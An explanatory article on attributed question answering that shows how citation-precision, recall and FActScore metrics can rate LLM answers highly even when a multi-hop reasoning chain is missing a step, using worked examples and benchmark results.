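# Why attribution precision can stay high while multi-hop reasoning in LLM answers is broken

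## Cited answers to questions that need several facts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI search tools, can answer a question in several sentences and cite a document for each one. Researchers call this task attributed question answering, and they usually grade it by checking whether each cited document supports its sentence. Some questions require linking several facts. Suppose someone asks who owns the record label of the guitarist who performed on the Top Gun theme. The answer depends on three facts: Steve Stevens played guitar on the theme, Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records, and Warner Music Group owns Warner Bros. Records (renamed Warner Records in 2019). Each fact shares a name with the next, so a reader can follow the names from the film to the company.

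Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicScore*, a study of how well cited answers hold together as arguments, printed a model's answer to this question. Shortened, it consists of four statements, each with a citation:

1. Steve Stevens performed the guitar part of the Top Gun theme.
2. Stevens released an album titled *Atomic Playboys*.
3. Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, California.
4. Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group, and its founder was James Conkling.

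The final answer, Warner Music Group, is correct, but no statement connects Stevens with Warner Bros. Records. Two statements are about the guitarist and two are about the company, and a reader can link the two pairs only by already knowing that Warner Bros. released *Atomic Playboys* in 1989. Guessing the label would be unreliable, because Columbia released the theme as a single and Ark 21 released Stevens's second solo album. The answer still scored 0.9 out of 1 for attribution precision, the share of an answer's citations that support their statements.

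### How a model comes to cite its sources

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines the task in its simplest form. A system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one passage in a fixed collection, which in the experiments was the paragraphs of Wikipedia. For a question about the order of the Netflix Marvel series, the answer lists six titles and the pointer leads to a paragraph with their dates. Human raters then judge whether they can understand the response and whether the passage fully supports it. Bohnet and colleagues deliberately did not ask raters whether the answer is true, because truth is hard to judge for all but the simplest questions, whereas a reader who has the source can decide how far to trust it.

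In this form one passage has to support the whole answer, so a rater who checks the support also checks most of the reasoning. This doesn't hold for longer answers, which Bohnet and colleagues saw as sequences of statements, many needing their own citations. Their working hypothesis was that progress on the simple task would extend to these answers. But for the Top Gun question, no single passage need contain the answer. A rater can check the four statements one by one and approve them all without asking whether they lead from the film to Warner Music Group.

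Systems produce cited answers in two main ways. In retrieve-then-read, a search component fetches passages for the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In post-hoc retrieval, the model first answers from what it learned in training, and a search using both the question and the answer then looks for supporting passages. A survey of the field, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), calls these post-retrieval and post-generation attribution. Bohnet and colleagues also tried a rarer design with no search engine, in which a model produced both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing while writing takes a single pass but depends on the model keeping to the required format, while tracing sources afterwards works with models that haven't been trained to cite but requires a second stage.

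A chain can break under either procedure. A search that starts from the Top Gun question can use the film's name, but not the name of Stevens or his label. Post-hoc systems often split an answer into single facts and look for evidence for each, so they don't search for facts that the answer omits.

Yan and colleagues asked models for an answer in two parts. The long answer gives the reasoning in a series of short statements with citations. The short answer that follows is a name, date or phrase, here "Warner Music Group". It has no citation of its own, unlike the short answer in the task of Bohnet and colleagues. Its only support is the long answer, and citations cannot show whether the short answer follows from it.

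### Hops, bridges and three sets of questions

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining two or more facts, each of which is called a hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. Answering it requires identifying him as Thom Yorke and then looking up when he was born. Yorke is the bridge entity, which is the person, place or thing that two successive facts share. The Top Gun question has three hops and two bridge entities, Stevens and Warner Bros. Records. The printed answer mentions both entities but leaves out the fact that should connect them.

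Researchers count hops differently. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) treats a hop as a move from one text to another, so the number of hops is the number of texts a reader needs, however many inferences those texts require. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) treat each hop as a reasoning step that relies critically on the result of an earlier one. The two counts often agree, but they differ in one of the examples below.

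Studies of cited answers repeatedly use three collections of questions that need several facts, and Yan and colleagues used all three. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia, most of them connected by a hyperlink, and asked for questions that needed both. They collected 112,779 questions. One reads "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The paragraph on the basketball tournament names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the paragraph on Hield gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. When Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions, they found that 42 were like this one, requiring the reader to identify a bridge entity (here, Hield) before taking the second hop. Another 27 compared two things, such as the number of members in two bands, and 15 asked for something that met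 several conditions at once. Six needed only one of the two paragraphs.

A bridge entity is also hard to search for, since the question does not name it. Yang and colleagues tested their 2018 model in two settings. In one, it was given the two necessary paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones, and in the other it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the gold answer (the reference answer supplied with the question), its score on bridge questions fell from 59 to 30 when it had to search. On comparison questions, which usually name both of the things compared, it fell only from 55 to 51. Current systems search far better than that model did, but bridge questions still leave out a name that would help the search.

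HotpotQA also records which sentences the workers used to reach each answer, but not how those sentences combine. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, therefore built 2WikiMultiHopQA, in which every question comes with its reasoning path written out as triples of subject, relation and object. They generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and Wikidata, a structured database of facts. The path for "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" has two triples, which state that the father of the 7th Earl was the 6th Earl and that the father of the 6th Earl was the 5th.

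Here the two ways of counting hops give different numbers. The question requires two facts from two texts, plus the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. Neither Wikipedia article needs to state that rule, and a citation to them would not cover it. Ho and colleagues used 28 such rules to write what they call inference questions, the smallest of their four types, with 7,478 examples. *ConRAG* (2026) notes that the wording of these questions gives no hint of the bridge. A compositional question, such as the one about the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*, does mention that there is a company to find. The remaining types compare two entities either directly or through a bridge, for example by asking which of two films has the director who was born first.

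Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, the third collection, by joining single-hop questions from five older datasets into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. They selected the questions so that a model could not easily skip a step. One of them is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Other questions branch, so the reasoning is not strictly a chain. One asks in what year the first McDonald's opened in England, but describes McDonald's as the thing that gave McDonaldization its name and England as the country where Horndean lies. A model can do these two look-ups independently and combine the results in the last step.

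MuSiQue is still in use, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) reports results on its 2,417 answerable development questions, of which 760 have three hops and 405 have four. The paper scores only the short answer, which must exactly match one of the accepted forms.

### True, supported, valid, correct

In a good answer to a multi-hop question, the statements are true, the citations support them, the conclusion follows from them, and the final answer is correct. Each of these four properties can hold without the others, but people who read a well-cited paragraph tend to assume they occur together.

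A citation can most easily support a false statement when the source is out of date. The HotpotQA paragraph on Buddy Hield comes from an October 2017 copy of Wikipedia. It supports the statement that Hield plays for Sacramento even if he has since changed teams.

Measured support and correctness also diverge. Bohnet and colleagues compared systems on single-passage questions, with human raters judging 1,000 answers from each system. For their best retrieve-then-read system, the cited passage supported 65.5% of its answers, and 41.1% of its answers exactly matched the gold answer. For the best post-hoc system, the figures were 55.6% and 49.5%, so the system with better support matched the gold answer less often. Part of the divergence arises because exact matching rejects right answers in unexpected wording and some of the gold answers were out of date. Even so, the experiment gives little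 reason to infer one measure from the other.

Validity, the property of a conclusion that follows from its premises, is the one the Top Gun answer lacks. A conclusion follows when anyone who accepts the statements must accept it too, with no help from further facts. Two lines are enough to show that truth and support do not secure this. Imagine that a model answers the Billy Giles question as follows, with a citation after each line to an encyclopedia article that confirms it:

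> Billy Giles died in Belfast.
> The currency of Ireland is the euro.

The model concludes that the answer is the euro. Both lines are true and both citations are good, but the conclusion is false because Belfast is in the part of the island that belongs to the United Kingdom. If the second line were "The currency of the United Kingdom is the pound sterling" and the conclusion were the pound, the final answer would be correct, but the argument would still lack a step, because neither line says that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. Most readers would supply that fact without thinking, but few could supply the name of Steve Stevens's label. Deciding how much an answer may leave to its reader takes judgment, and that judgment affects how many answers are counted as broken.

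A model can also reason correctly from a false premise. If it had written that Giles died in Dublin and that Dublin uses the euro, the conclusion would follow, but the first statement would be false. A citation check is well suited to catching that error, because it involves a single statement that can be compared with an article on Giles. In the Belfast versions, the error is in the inference from one statement to the next, which no sentence states and so no citation can support or fail to support.

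Yan and colleagues list "deductive gaps, ambiguous logical links, or redundant premises" as defects that an answer can have even when evidence supports every statement in it. A deductive gap, or missing step, is a fact or inference that the conclusion needs but the answer omits, such as the name of Stevens's label. An ambiguous link is a connection between two statements that holds only under one reading of a term. For example, "Ireland" can mean the island that includes Belfast or the state that uses the euro. A redundant premise is a supported statement that the derivation does not need, as the Burbank address would be even if the rest of the Top Gun chain were in place.

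## What attribution precision measures and what it leaves out

Citation checks are meant to spare readers from discovering that a cited source does not support the sentence citing it. Designers of these checks differ on how much support is enough and how to treat sentences without citations, so the same answer can receive different precision scores. All of these checks compare statements with sources, and they compare statements with each other only rarely and by accident.

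### The human standard and its automatic form

Most of the checks derive from Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard for human raters that *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduced. Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The definition does not require *s* to be true.

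Many sentences, such as "He was 25 years old", have no definite meaning alone. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a paraphrase that keeps the sentence's meaning but needs no context. If the sentence follows a question about George Harrison's first solo album, the paraphrase would be "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A sentence whose meaning is unclear even in context fails, whatever the source contains. The standard also allows some inference. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the paraphrase without stating his age. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly accept "certain forms of multi-hop reasoning" of this kind, so a statement may combine several facts and still pass.

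In Rashkin and colleagues' study, five raters judged each output in two steps. They first read it without the source and decided whether they understood all of it, then read the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. They gave one verdict for the whole output, because a single unsupported part was enough to fail it. The researchers deliberately left relevance and non-redundancy to other measures.

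Bohnet and colleagues put the same two questions to raters in their work on single-passage answers. Their score for a system is the share of *n* test questions on which most raters approved the answer and its passage:

$$\text{AIS score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the majority found answer *i* attributable and 0 otherwise. AutoAIS has the same formula, but the verdict comes from an entailment model, which is a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Bohnet and colleagues recommended the automatic version for use during development and kept human ratings as the final measure.

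### Precision and recall

When an answer has several statements, each with several citations, a statement can lack support and a citation can be useless. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave each fault its own score. Their benchmark, ALCE, divides an answer into *m* statements, usually sentences. Write $C_i$ for the passages that statement $s_i$ cites, and let φ(*a*, *b*) be 1 if the entailment model judges that text *b* follows from text *a*, and 0 if not. Citation recall is then

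$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \varphi(\text{all passages in } C_i \text{ joined},\; s_i)$$

and a statement with no citation scores 0. Because the model reads the passages as one text, two passages that each contain half of a statement can support it together.

Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation scores 0 if the joined passages do not support its statement. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which Gao and colleagues define by two conditions that must both hold for a cited passage *c*:

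$$\varphi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(\text{the other passages in } C_i \text{ joined},\; s_i) = 1$$

ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant when the cited passage does not support the statement alone and the other cited passages do. If a statement needs one fact from each of two passages, neither passage supports it alone, but removing either leaves it unsupported, so both citations score 1. ALCE can therefore detect a two-hop inference when the whole inference is inside one statement. If two passages each support the statement alone, both citations also score 1, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim and Gao and colleagues did not want to discourage this.

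Gao and colleagues found that the entailment model's judgments matched those of human annotators in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. They also tried to game their own benchmark by returning the top search result as the answer and citing it. This produced almost perfect citation scores, and only the separate measures of fluency and correctness caught it. They noted that their questions did not cover multi-hop reasoning.

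Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, replaced the entailment model with GPT-4o and gave credit for partial support. Yan and colleagues use this method for the precision figures in their study, under the label AutoAIS, and write it out in an appendix. With *N* citations in total, each linking a statement *s* to a cited text *c*, and with *Q* for the question and *LA* for the long answer, the formulas are:

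$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sum of Rel}(Q, s, c) \text{ over all citations}}{N}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} S(s_i), \qquad S(s_i) = \begin{cases}\text{Supp}(Q, s_i, C_i) & \text{if } s_i \text{ has citations}\\ 1 - \text{Need}(Q, LA, s_i) & \text{if it has none}\end{cases}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' version, Rel is 1 if the cited text supports at least one key point of the statement, and 0 otherwise. Supp is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Need is 1 if an uncited statement should have had a citation. They exempt opening sentences, transitions, and any "summary or reasoning based on the previous response content", which get a recall of 1 without a source.

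ALCE and LongCite can grade one citation in opposite ways. The fourth statement of the Top Gun answer gives both the owner of Warner Bros. Records and the name of its founder. If the cited document confirmed only the owner, the citation would score 0 in ALCE and 1 in LongCite. A LongCite precision of 1.0 is therefore compatible with an answer whose sources support only half of what it states. (The 0.9 that Yan and colleagues give for the Top Gun answer must come from graded marks or from citations that they cut when they shortened it, because four yes-or-no marks cannot average 0.9.)

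FActScore does not involve citations at all. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text *y* into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each, and check them against a trusted collection such as Wikipedia:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of atomic facts in } y \text{ that the collection supports}}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the collection supports a fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the collection does not contradict or repeat itself. The equal-weight assumption matters most for a chain of reasoning. It gives the name of Stevens's label the same weight as the label's address in Burbank. Min and colleagues also point out that the score does not measure recall, so a text with fewer facts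 may score higher.

All of these measures are still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps Min and colleagues' definition and its three assumptions. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses ALCE's scores to evaluate a small model that added citations to answers Llama 3.1 70B had written. The small model's citations had higher precision than the large model's own (65.9% against 58.1%) but lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%). *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic recall score for sentences and adds a precision score, because recall alone rewards a system for retrieving many useless documents. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) uses AutoAIS with the same entailment model as ALCE, and switches to GPT-4o for documents too long for that model. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*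 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps LongCite's scoring but replaces GPT-4o with a newer open model.

Ordinary citation errors used to be common enough to hide the weaknesses of these scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on HotpotQA questions for which it had to pick out individual sentences from about 9,000 words of text, and measured precision of only 62.3% and recall of 55.7%. As models get better at citing, a larger share of the remaining faults will be ones the scores miss.

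### Three versions of one answer

A complete answer to the Top Gun question needs one statement for each hop: the guitarist, his label and the label's owner. In the first version of the answer, each statement has one citation to a document that fully supports it. The second version omits the middle statement and its citation. The third keeps that statement but cites a document that does not mention Stevens's label. The final answer is Warner Music Group in all three versions.

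| Version | Precision | Recall | FActScore | Does the conclusion follow from the statements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/3 = 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Middle step deleted | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Middle step stated, wrong document cited | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.0 | Yes |

Precision and recall are the same under ALCE's rules and LongCite's. FActScore is 1.0 throughout, provided the trusted collection confirms who Stevens recorded for.

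A system that cannot find a source for the middle step scores higher on both citation measures if it leaves the step out than if it cites the wrong document. A reader of the wrongly cited answer can open the document, see that it does not support the claim about the label, and look for a better one, whereas a reader of the shortened answer has no claim to check. Developers who train or select systems on these scores therefore reward the omission. If the system instead states the middle step without a citation, precision is also 1.0, because precision averages over citations and an uncited statement has none. Recall stays at 0.67 unless LongCite's evaluator model classifies the step as reasoning from earlier sentences and exempts it.

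Yan and colleagues give a similar example, in which GPT-4o was asked where the employer of Ulrich Walter, a German astronaut, has its headquarters. The model wrote that Walter completed his basic training at the German Aerospace Center, that the centre is commonly called DLR, and that DLR has a Lander Control Center in Cologne. It never stated that DLR employed him, and a control centre need not be in the same city as a headquarters. Yan and colleagues classed the chain as broken, yet the answer scored 1.0 both on FActScore and on F1, which combines LongCite's precision and recall. Claude 4.5 named DLR as Walter's employer and Cologne as the site of its headquarters. Its answer, which they classed as connected, scored 0.88 and 0.85. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

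### Why an average can miss a missing step

The Top Gun calculation is an instance of a general argument with three premises:

- The score is an average of marks for single statements or single citations.
- Each mark depends only on one statement and its sources.
- The final answer receives no mark.

If these conditions hold, reordering the statements cannot change the score, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. An answer that moves from the film to the guitarist to the label to the owner would get the same score if its sentences were shuffled.

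The effect of a deletion takes one line of algebra. Let *m* statements have an average mark *A*, and delete one whose mark is *g*. The average changes by

$$\frac{A - g}{m - 1}$$

When every mark is 1, *A* and *g* are equal and the score does not move. When the deleted statement had a below-average mark, the score rises, as it did from 0.67 to 1.0 in the Top Gun example. The score falls only if the deleted statement had an above-average mark, and then it would fall by the same amount if the statement had been irrelevant to the question. The formula contains *g*, the quality of the statement's support, and nothing about whether the conclusion needs it. (By the same algebra, a well-supported statement that adds nothing to the argument raises any average below 1.)

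Actual scoring methods do not fully satisfy the premises. Under AIS, a sentence's mark can depend on earlier sentences, because a rater has to understand it in context. If an answer opened with "He recorded for Warner Bros. Records", the rater would not know who "he" was, and the sentence would fail. Shuffling an answer can therefore lower its AIS score. The loss comes from pronouns and other words that refer to earlier sentences, so it disappears when every sentence uses full names. Some automatic methods make that change before checking anything. For example, the method of Yan, Chen and colleagues writes out the subject of each sentence, because a search for a sentence that begins with "It" returns little of use.

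Raters who judge an answer as a whole have slightly more grounds to object. Rashkin and colleagues tell them to fail an output that misrepresents its source through misleading wording or missing context. A strict rater might feel that the shortened Top Gun answer implies Warner Bros. Records was Stevens's label, because it mentions the company straight after him. However, the instructions direct raters to what the output states and what its words refer to, and an implication that comes from placing two sentences together is neither. A single verdict for the whole answer also increases the reward for omission, since the version with the wrong document would score 0 instead of 0.67, while the version without the middle step would still pass.

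FActScore's human raters came closer to judging how facts relate. They could rate a fact irrelevant to the prompt, and Min and colleagues found that some facts received this rating because they depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. For the search engine Perplexity, raters marked 64.9% of the material as supported, 11.1% as unsupported and 14.8% as irrelevant, and the engine declined to answer the remaining 9.3% of prompts. Its published score of 71.5% matches a calculation that counts irrelevant facts as failures, and excluding them would raise it to about 85%. The formula has no term for relevance, and the irrelevant rating applies to facts that should not be there, so it would not have revealed the absence of Stevens's label.

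LongCite instructs its evaluator model to decide whether the source supports a cited statement, and what kind of sentence an uncited statement is. The model also receives the question with every statement, and the whole answer with uncited ones, so it could in principle detect that a statement does not help to answer the question, but its instructions do not ask for this. If the shortened Top Gun answer ended with "Therefore the owner is Warner Music Group" and no citation, the model would receive the entire broken chain and have to decide whether this sentence was reasoning based on the earlier ones. A strict evaluator might decide that it was not, because it does not follow from them. An evaluator that relied on the word "therefore" would give it full credit.

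More context does not necessarily make an evaluator better at its assigned task. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a claim and its evidence, then added the question, the full response or both. The additions did not improve its verdicts on average and sometimes made them worse. The test concerned support for single claims, so it does not show what a model would do if asked to look for gaps in the reasoning.

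### If the conclusion has citations of its own

The premise that the final answer is not scored is the easiest to challenge, because a designer can require the answer to end with a full, cited sentence, such as "The owner of the record label of Steve Stevens, the guitarist on the Top Gun theme, is Warner Music Group". ALCE's recall then checks whether the cited passages, joined together, support this sentence. If none of them connects Stevens with Warner Bros. Records, the sentence should fail the check.

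With a capable entailment model, adding a concluding sentence to the answer lets the usual scores detect a break in the chain. If the intact answer includes this sentence, with citations to the three documents, all four statements are supported and all six citations are necessary, so recall and precision are both 1.0. If the shortened answer includes it, with citations to the two remaining documents, the concluding sentence has a recall of 0, which lowers the average to 0.67. Precision falls to 0.5, because ALCE gives no credit for the two citations of an unsupported statement. The break is detectable even though ALCE checks each statement separately, because the concluding sentence contains the whole chain. This is the best available defence of the usual scores, and for short chains, adding the sentence is an easy improvement.

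LongCite's more lenient rules take away much of the benefit. One of the two documents confirms that Stevens played on the theme, and the other confirms that Warner Music Group owns a record label. Each arguably supports a key point of the concluding sentence, so both citations can count as relevant and precision stays at a perfect 1.0. Recall would drop only to 0.83, because partial support counts as half.

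The defence also depends on the conclusion having citations. In Yan and colleagues' format, the short answer has none and does not count towards the average. Under ALCE's rules, an uncited conclusion scores 0 whether or not it follows. The intact answer would get a recall of 0.75 and the shortened one 0.67, but any three supported statements on any subject would also get 0.75 with the same uncited conclusion. Uncited sentences are common. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers with ALCE's method in 2025, citing whole documents, 25.8% of the sentences on one set of questions and 40.0% on another had no citation. These figures cover all kinds of sentences, and a conclusion is a natural place to omit citations because the writer has already given the sources. Wan and colleagues' own method removes the problem by building every sentence from chosen source sentences, which automatically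 become its citations.

Gao and colleagues allow at most three citations per statement because they found that more usually did not help. The conclusion of a four-hop question can need four documents, one for each hop, and would then fail under this limit even if the reasoning were perfect. Splitting the conclusion into atomic facts brings back the original problem. If a program splits the concluding sentence into "Stevens played on the Top Gun theme" and "Warner Music Group owns a record label", both facts pass, but the claim that connected them is lost.

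Even a perfect check of the conclusion does not test whether the written argument is complete, because it compares the conclusion with the cited documents, whereas a reader follows the statements in the answer. The printed Top Gun answer cites a document for its statement about the album *Atomic Playboys*. If that document also names the label that released the album, the joined documents support the conclusion, and the answer passes even though it never mentions the connection between the album and the label. This is a much milder fault than an unsupported conclusion, because the missing fact is in a cited document. But the reader still has to notice that a fact is missing and work out which document might contain it.

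### How well evaluator models combine sources

The evaluator has to work out what several passages establish together to catch a gap when checking the concluding sentence. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CAQA to test this ability in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*. They took groups of linked facts from Freebase, a database in which each fact links two entities, and had ChatGPT rewrite them as citations. Each of the 161,174 examples has a question, an answer, some evidence and a label for how the evidence supports the answer. Support can come from a single citation, from independent facts in several citations (union), from facts in several citations that share an entity (intersection), or from a chain of facts across citations (concatenation).

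The evaluator must choose supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant as its verdict. In one example of partial support, the question is who plays Patrick in the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The answer is Heath Ledger, and the cited passage lists him in the cast but doesn't name his character. For chains, Hu and colleagues produced partial support by deleting one fact at random from the evidence. The result closely resembles the last sentence of the shortened Top Gun answer, where the sources lack one link.

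These are some of the results, given as micro-F1, which here is the share of correct verdicts. The first five models had no worked examples in their instructions.

| Evaluator | Single citation | Chain | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.514 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o | 0.676 | 0.591 | 0.470 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.672 | 0.473 | 0.444 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.545 | 0.499 |
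| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.593 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on CAQA | 0.953 | 0.850 | 0.939 | 0.945 |

The GPT models were clearly worse on chains than on single citations. The large open models were not, although they scored lower on single citations to begin with, and GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B scored about the same on chains. The results therefore don't show that evaluators in general do worse when they have to combine sources. Still, none of the untrained models reached 0.6 on chains.

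Evaluators had even more trouble recognising partial support. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.456, or 0.520 with worked examples, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.168. Hu and colleagues found that evaluators often mistook partial support for full support, and suspected that shared keywords were the cause. An evaluator misled in this way would approve the concluding sentence of the shortened Top Gun answer, because the two documents contain nearly all of its names. FActScore reports a similar overestimate. On 200 partially supported answers, human annotators found that the evidence supported 58% of the facts, whereas GPT-4 put the figure at 84%.

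Training on CAQA raised nearly every score above 0.9, but chains remained the weakest category, and little of the gain carried over to other material. After training, Vicuna 13B, an open model, scored 0.933 overall on CAQA but 0.38 on 215 answers from ALCE that Hu and colleagues labelled by hand. A little extra training on such answers raised the latter score to 0.52. The databases and templates used to build CAQA probably produce regularities that a model can learn without getting much better at judging evidence.

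Li and colleagues used answers from real systems and a simpler choice between "attributable" and "not attributable", but a GPT-3.5 model trained for the task still reached only about 80%. They also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. In over 66% of them, the model missed a detail or failed to draw an inference that people draw easily. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators saw the whole web page, while the model was given only an extract.

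All these evaluators date from 2024 or earlier, and current models reason far better, so the figures probably overstate the weakness of a check that uses a current model. But some researchers still use older ones. Wan and colleagues' 2025 experiments used the same entailment model that ALCE had used in 2023. In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their newer evaluator, Qwen3-Next-80B, with human annotators and found exact agreement in 81.0% of cases. That is an overall figure on LongCite's scoring scheme, which does not separate out statements that rest on several linked facts.

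Wang and colleagues also found that a sound inference can look unsupported when the cited chunks are too small. They divided source documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked models to cite chunks. In one example, a sentence introduces a man named Alberic III, and the sentences after it describe the family relationship that the question asks about. With one-sentence chunks, the model gave the right answer but cited only the sentence with the name, so the answer failed the check. When a chunk was a paragraph, the same fact passed. Across 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, the best score never came from the smallest chunks. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.398 with two-sentence chunks and 0.677 with four-sentence chunks. Chunk size also changed the ranking of models. With two-sentence chunks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.536,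 higher than both Llama 3.3 70B and a model with 120 billion parameters, but both larger models scored higher than it with four-sentence chunks.

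## Missing steps between supported statements

An answer has a missing step when its statements do not establish its conclusion, but would do so with the addition of a true fact or valid inference that it leaves out. Write *S* for the statements in the answer, *a* for the final answer expanded into a full sentence, and *K* for what the reader already knows. A missing step is a true statement *p*, narrower than *a*, such that

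$$S \cup K \nvdash a \quad\text{and}\quad S \cup K \cup \{p\} \vdash a$$

where ⊢ means "is enough to derive". If the answer omits several facts, *p* is all of them together. It has to be narrower than *a* because adding the conclusion itself to the premises would close any gap.

The missing step must also be true; otherwise, the answer has a mistaken inference. The Billy Giles answer that ended with the euro contained true statements but had a false conclusion, so no true fact could have completed it. The version that ended with the pound needed only the fact that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. A reader who knows nothing about Belfast cannot tell which answer to trust, because both go from a city to a currency with no stated connection.

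False statements and uncited statements are in *S*, where a reader can check them. A premise too obvious to state is in *K*, so the answer can omit it. The number of answers with missing steps therefore depends on how much *K* contains. If *K* contained every fact in an encyclopedia, hardly any correct answer could have a missing step, and most answers' statements would be unnecessary. If *K* were empty, an answer about someone's paternal grandfather would have to explain that this means a father's father.

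### What a reader can supply

We can judge whether an unstated premise is obvious by asking whether a reader would reach the conclusion from only the question and the answer's text. Yan and colleagues gave their human annotators two such tests. The first required the statements to form an unbroken path from something named in the question to the gold answer. LogicScore's Completeness measure automates this test. In the second, the annotators derived the short answer again from the statements, which had to entail it "without ambiguity or external knowledge".

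Replacing the names in an answer with invented ones largely prevents readers from filling gaps with what they already know. The Top Gun answer might become "Ann Bell played guitar on the theme. Bell released an album titled *Grey Harbour*. Corvid Records is in Denton. Corvid Records is a subsidiary of Halden Group." A reader asked who owns Bell's record label may guess Halden Group, because no other owner appears, but nothing in the text links Bell to Corvid. The reader can still use the rule about grandfathers, because ordinary words keep their meanings.

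The substitution also removes facts that almost everyone knows, such as the country Belfast is in, so it is better at locating gaps than at deciding whether they matter. To decide that, it helps to consider why someone would ask the question. A person who asks who owns the label of the guitarist on the Top Gun theme probably does not know the label, and may not know the guitarist. An answer should therefore state the facts a reader would have to find to answer the question, but it can usually omit definitions and general rules. Belfast's location is a borderline case because it is one of the hops in the MuSiQue question, but most readers already know it.

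### Three answers labelled "broken"

In the first version of the LogicScore paper, Yan and colleagues printed seven faulty answers from seven models and labelled five of them broken. Three of the five have quite different faults.

The clearest case is an answer from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to the question "What other county does the county where Imperial is located share a border with?" The answer has two cited statements. The first is that Imperial is in Pecos County, Texas, and the second is that Lancaster Crossing borders Crockett County. The gold answer is Crockett County, but neither statement mentions a border of Pecos County. The reasoning would be complete if the answer added that Pecos County borders Crockett County, or that Lancaster Crossing is in Pecos County, from which the border would follow. Few readers could supply either fact, and guessing would not help because Pecos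 County has several neighbours. The step is therefore missing under any reasonable choice of *K*.

The second question asks who voices the character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* whose name comes from a glowing species found on some beaches in Portugal. The gold answer is Mr. Lawrence. Llama 3.1 8B first repeated the question's description of the character as if it were a finding. It then stated that Mr. Lawrence voices Plankton, that Clancy Brown voices Mr. Krabs, and that no other characters have names taken from glowing species. It never identified the character as Plankton. If the character names were invented, a reader could not tell which of the two actors was the answer. With the real names, anyone who knows that some plankton glows will choose correctly, and others may do so by ruling out crabs. The label is fair because the answer omits something that the question asks the reader to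 find out, but the gap is much smaller than in the Imperial answer.

The third question is about a famous bridge in the city where the composer of *La costanza trionfante degl'amori e de gl'odii* was born. DeepSeek-R1 named the composer as Antonio Vivaldi and stated that his opera *Orlando furioso* was staged in Venice. Its next sentence, which has no citation, gives Venice as his birthplace. The last two sentences describe the Rialto Bridge as the oldest bridge over the Grand Canal and as a major tourist attraction. Yan and colleagues called this broken because, as they read it, the model inferred the birthplace from the staging of the opera, which would be poor evidence. But the answer states the birthplace outright, so a reader who accepts its statements can follow it from Vivaldi to the bridge. The fault is better described as a missing citation, which citation recall can detect unless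 the evaluator model exempts the sentence as an inference from the previous one.

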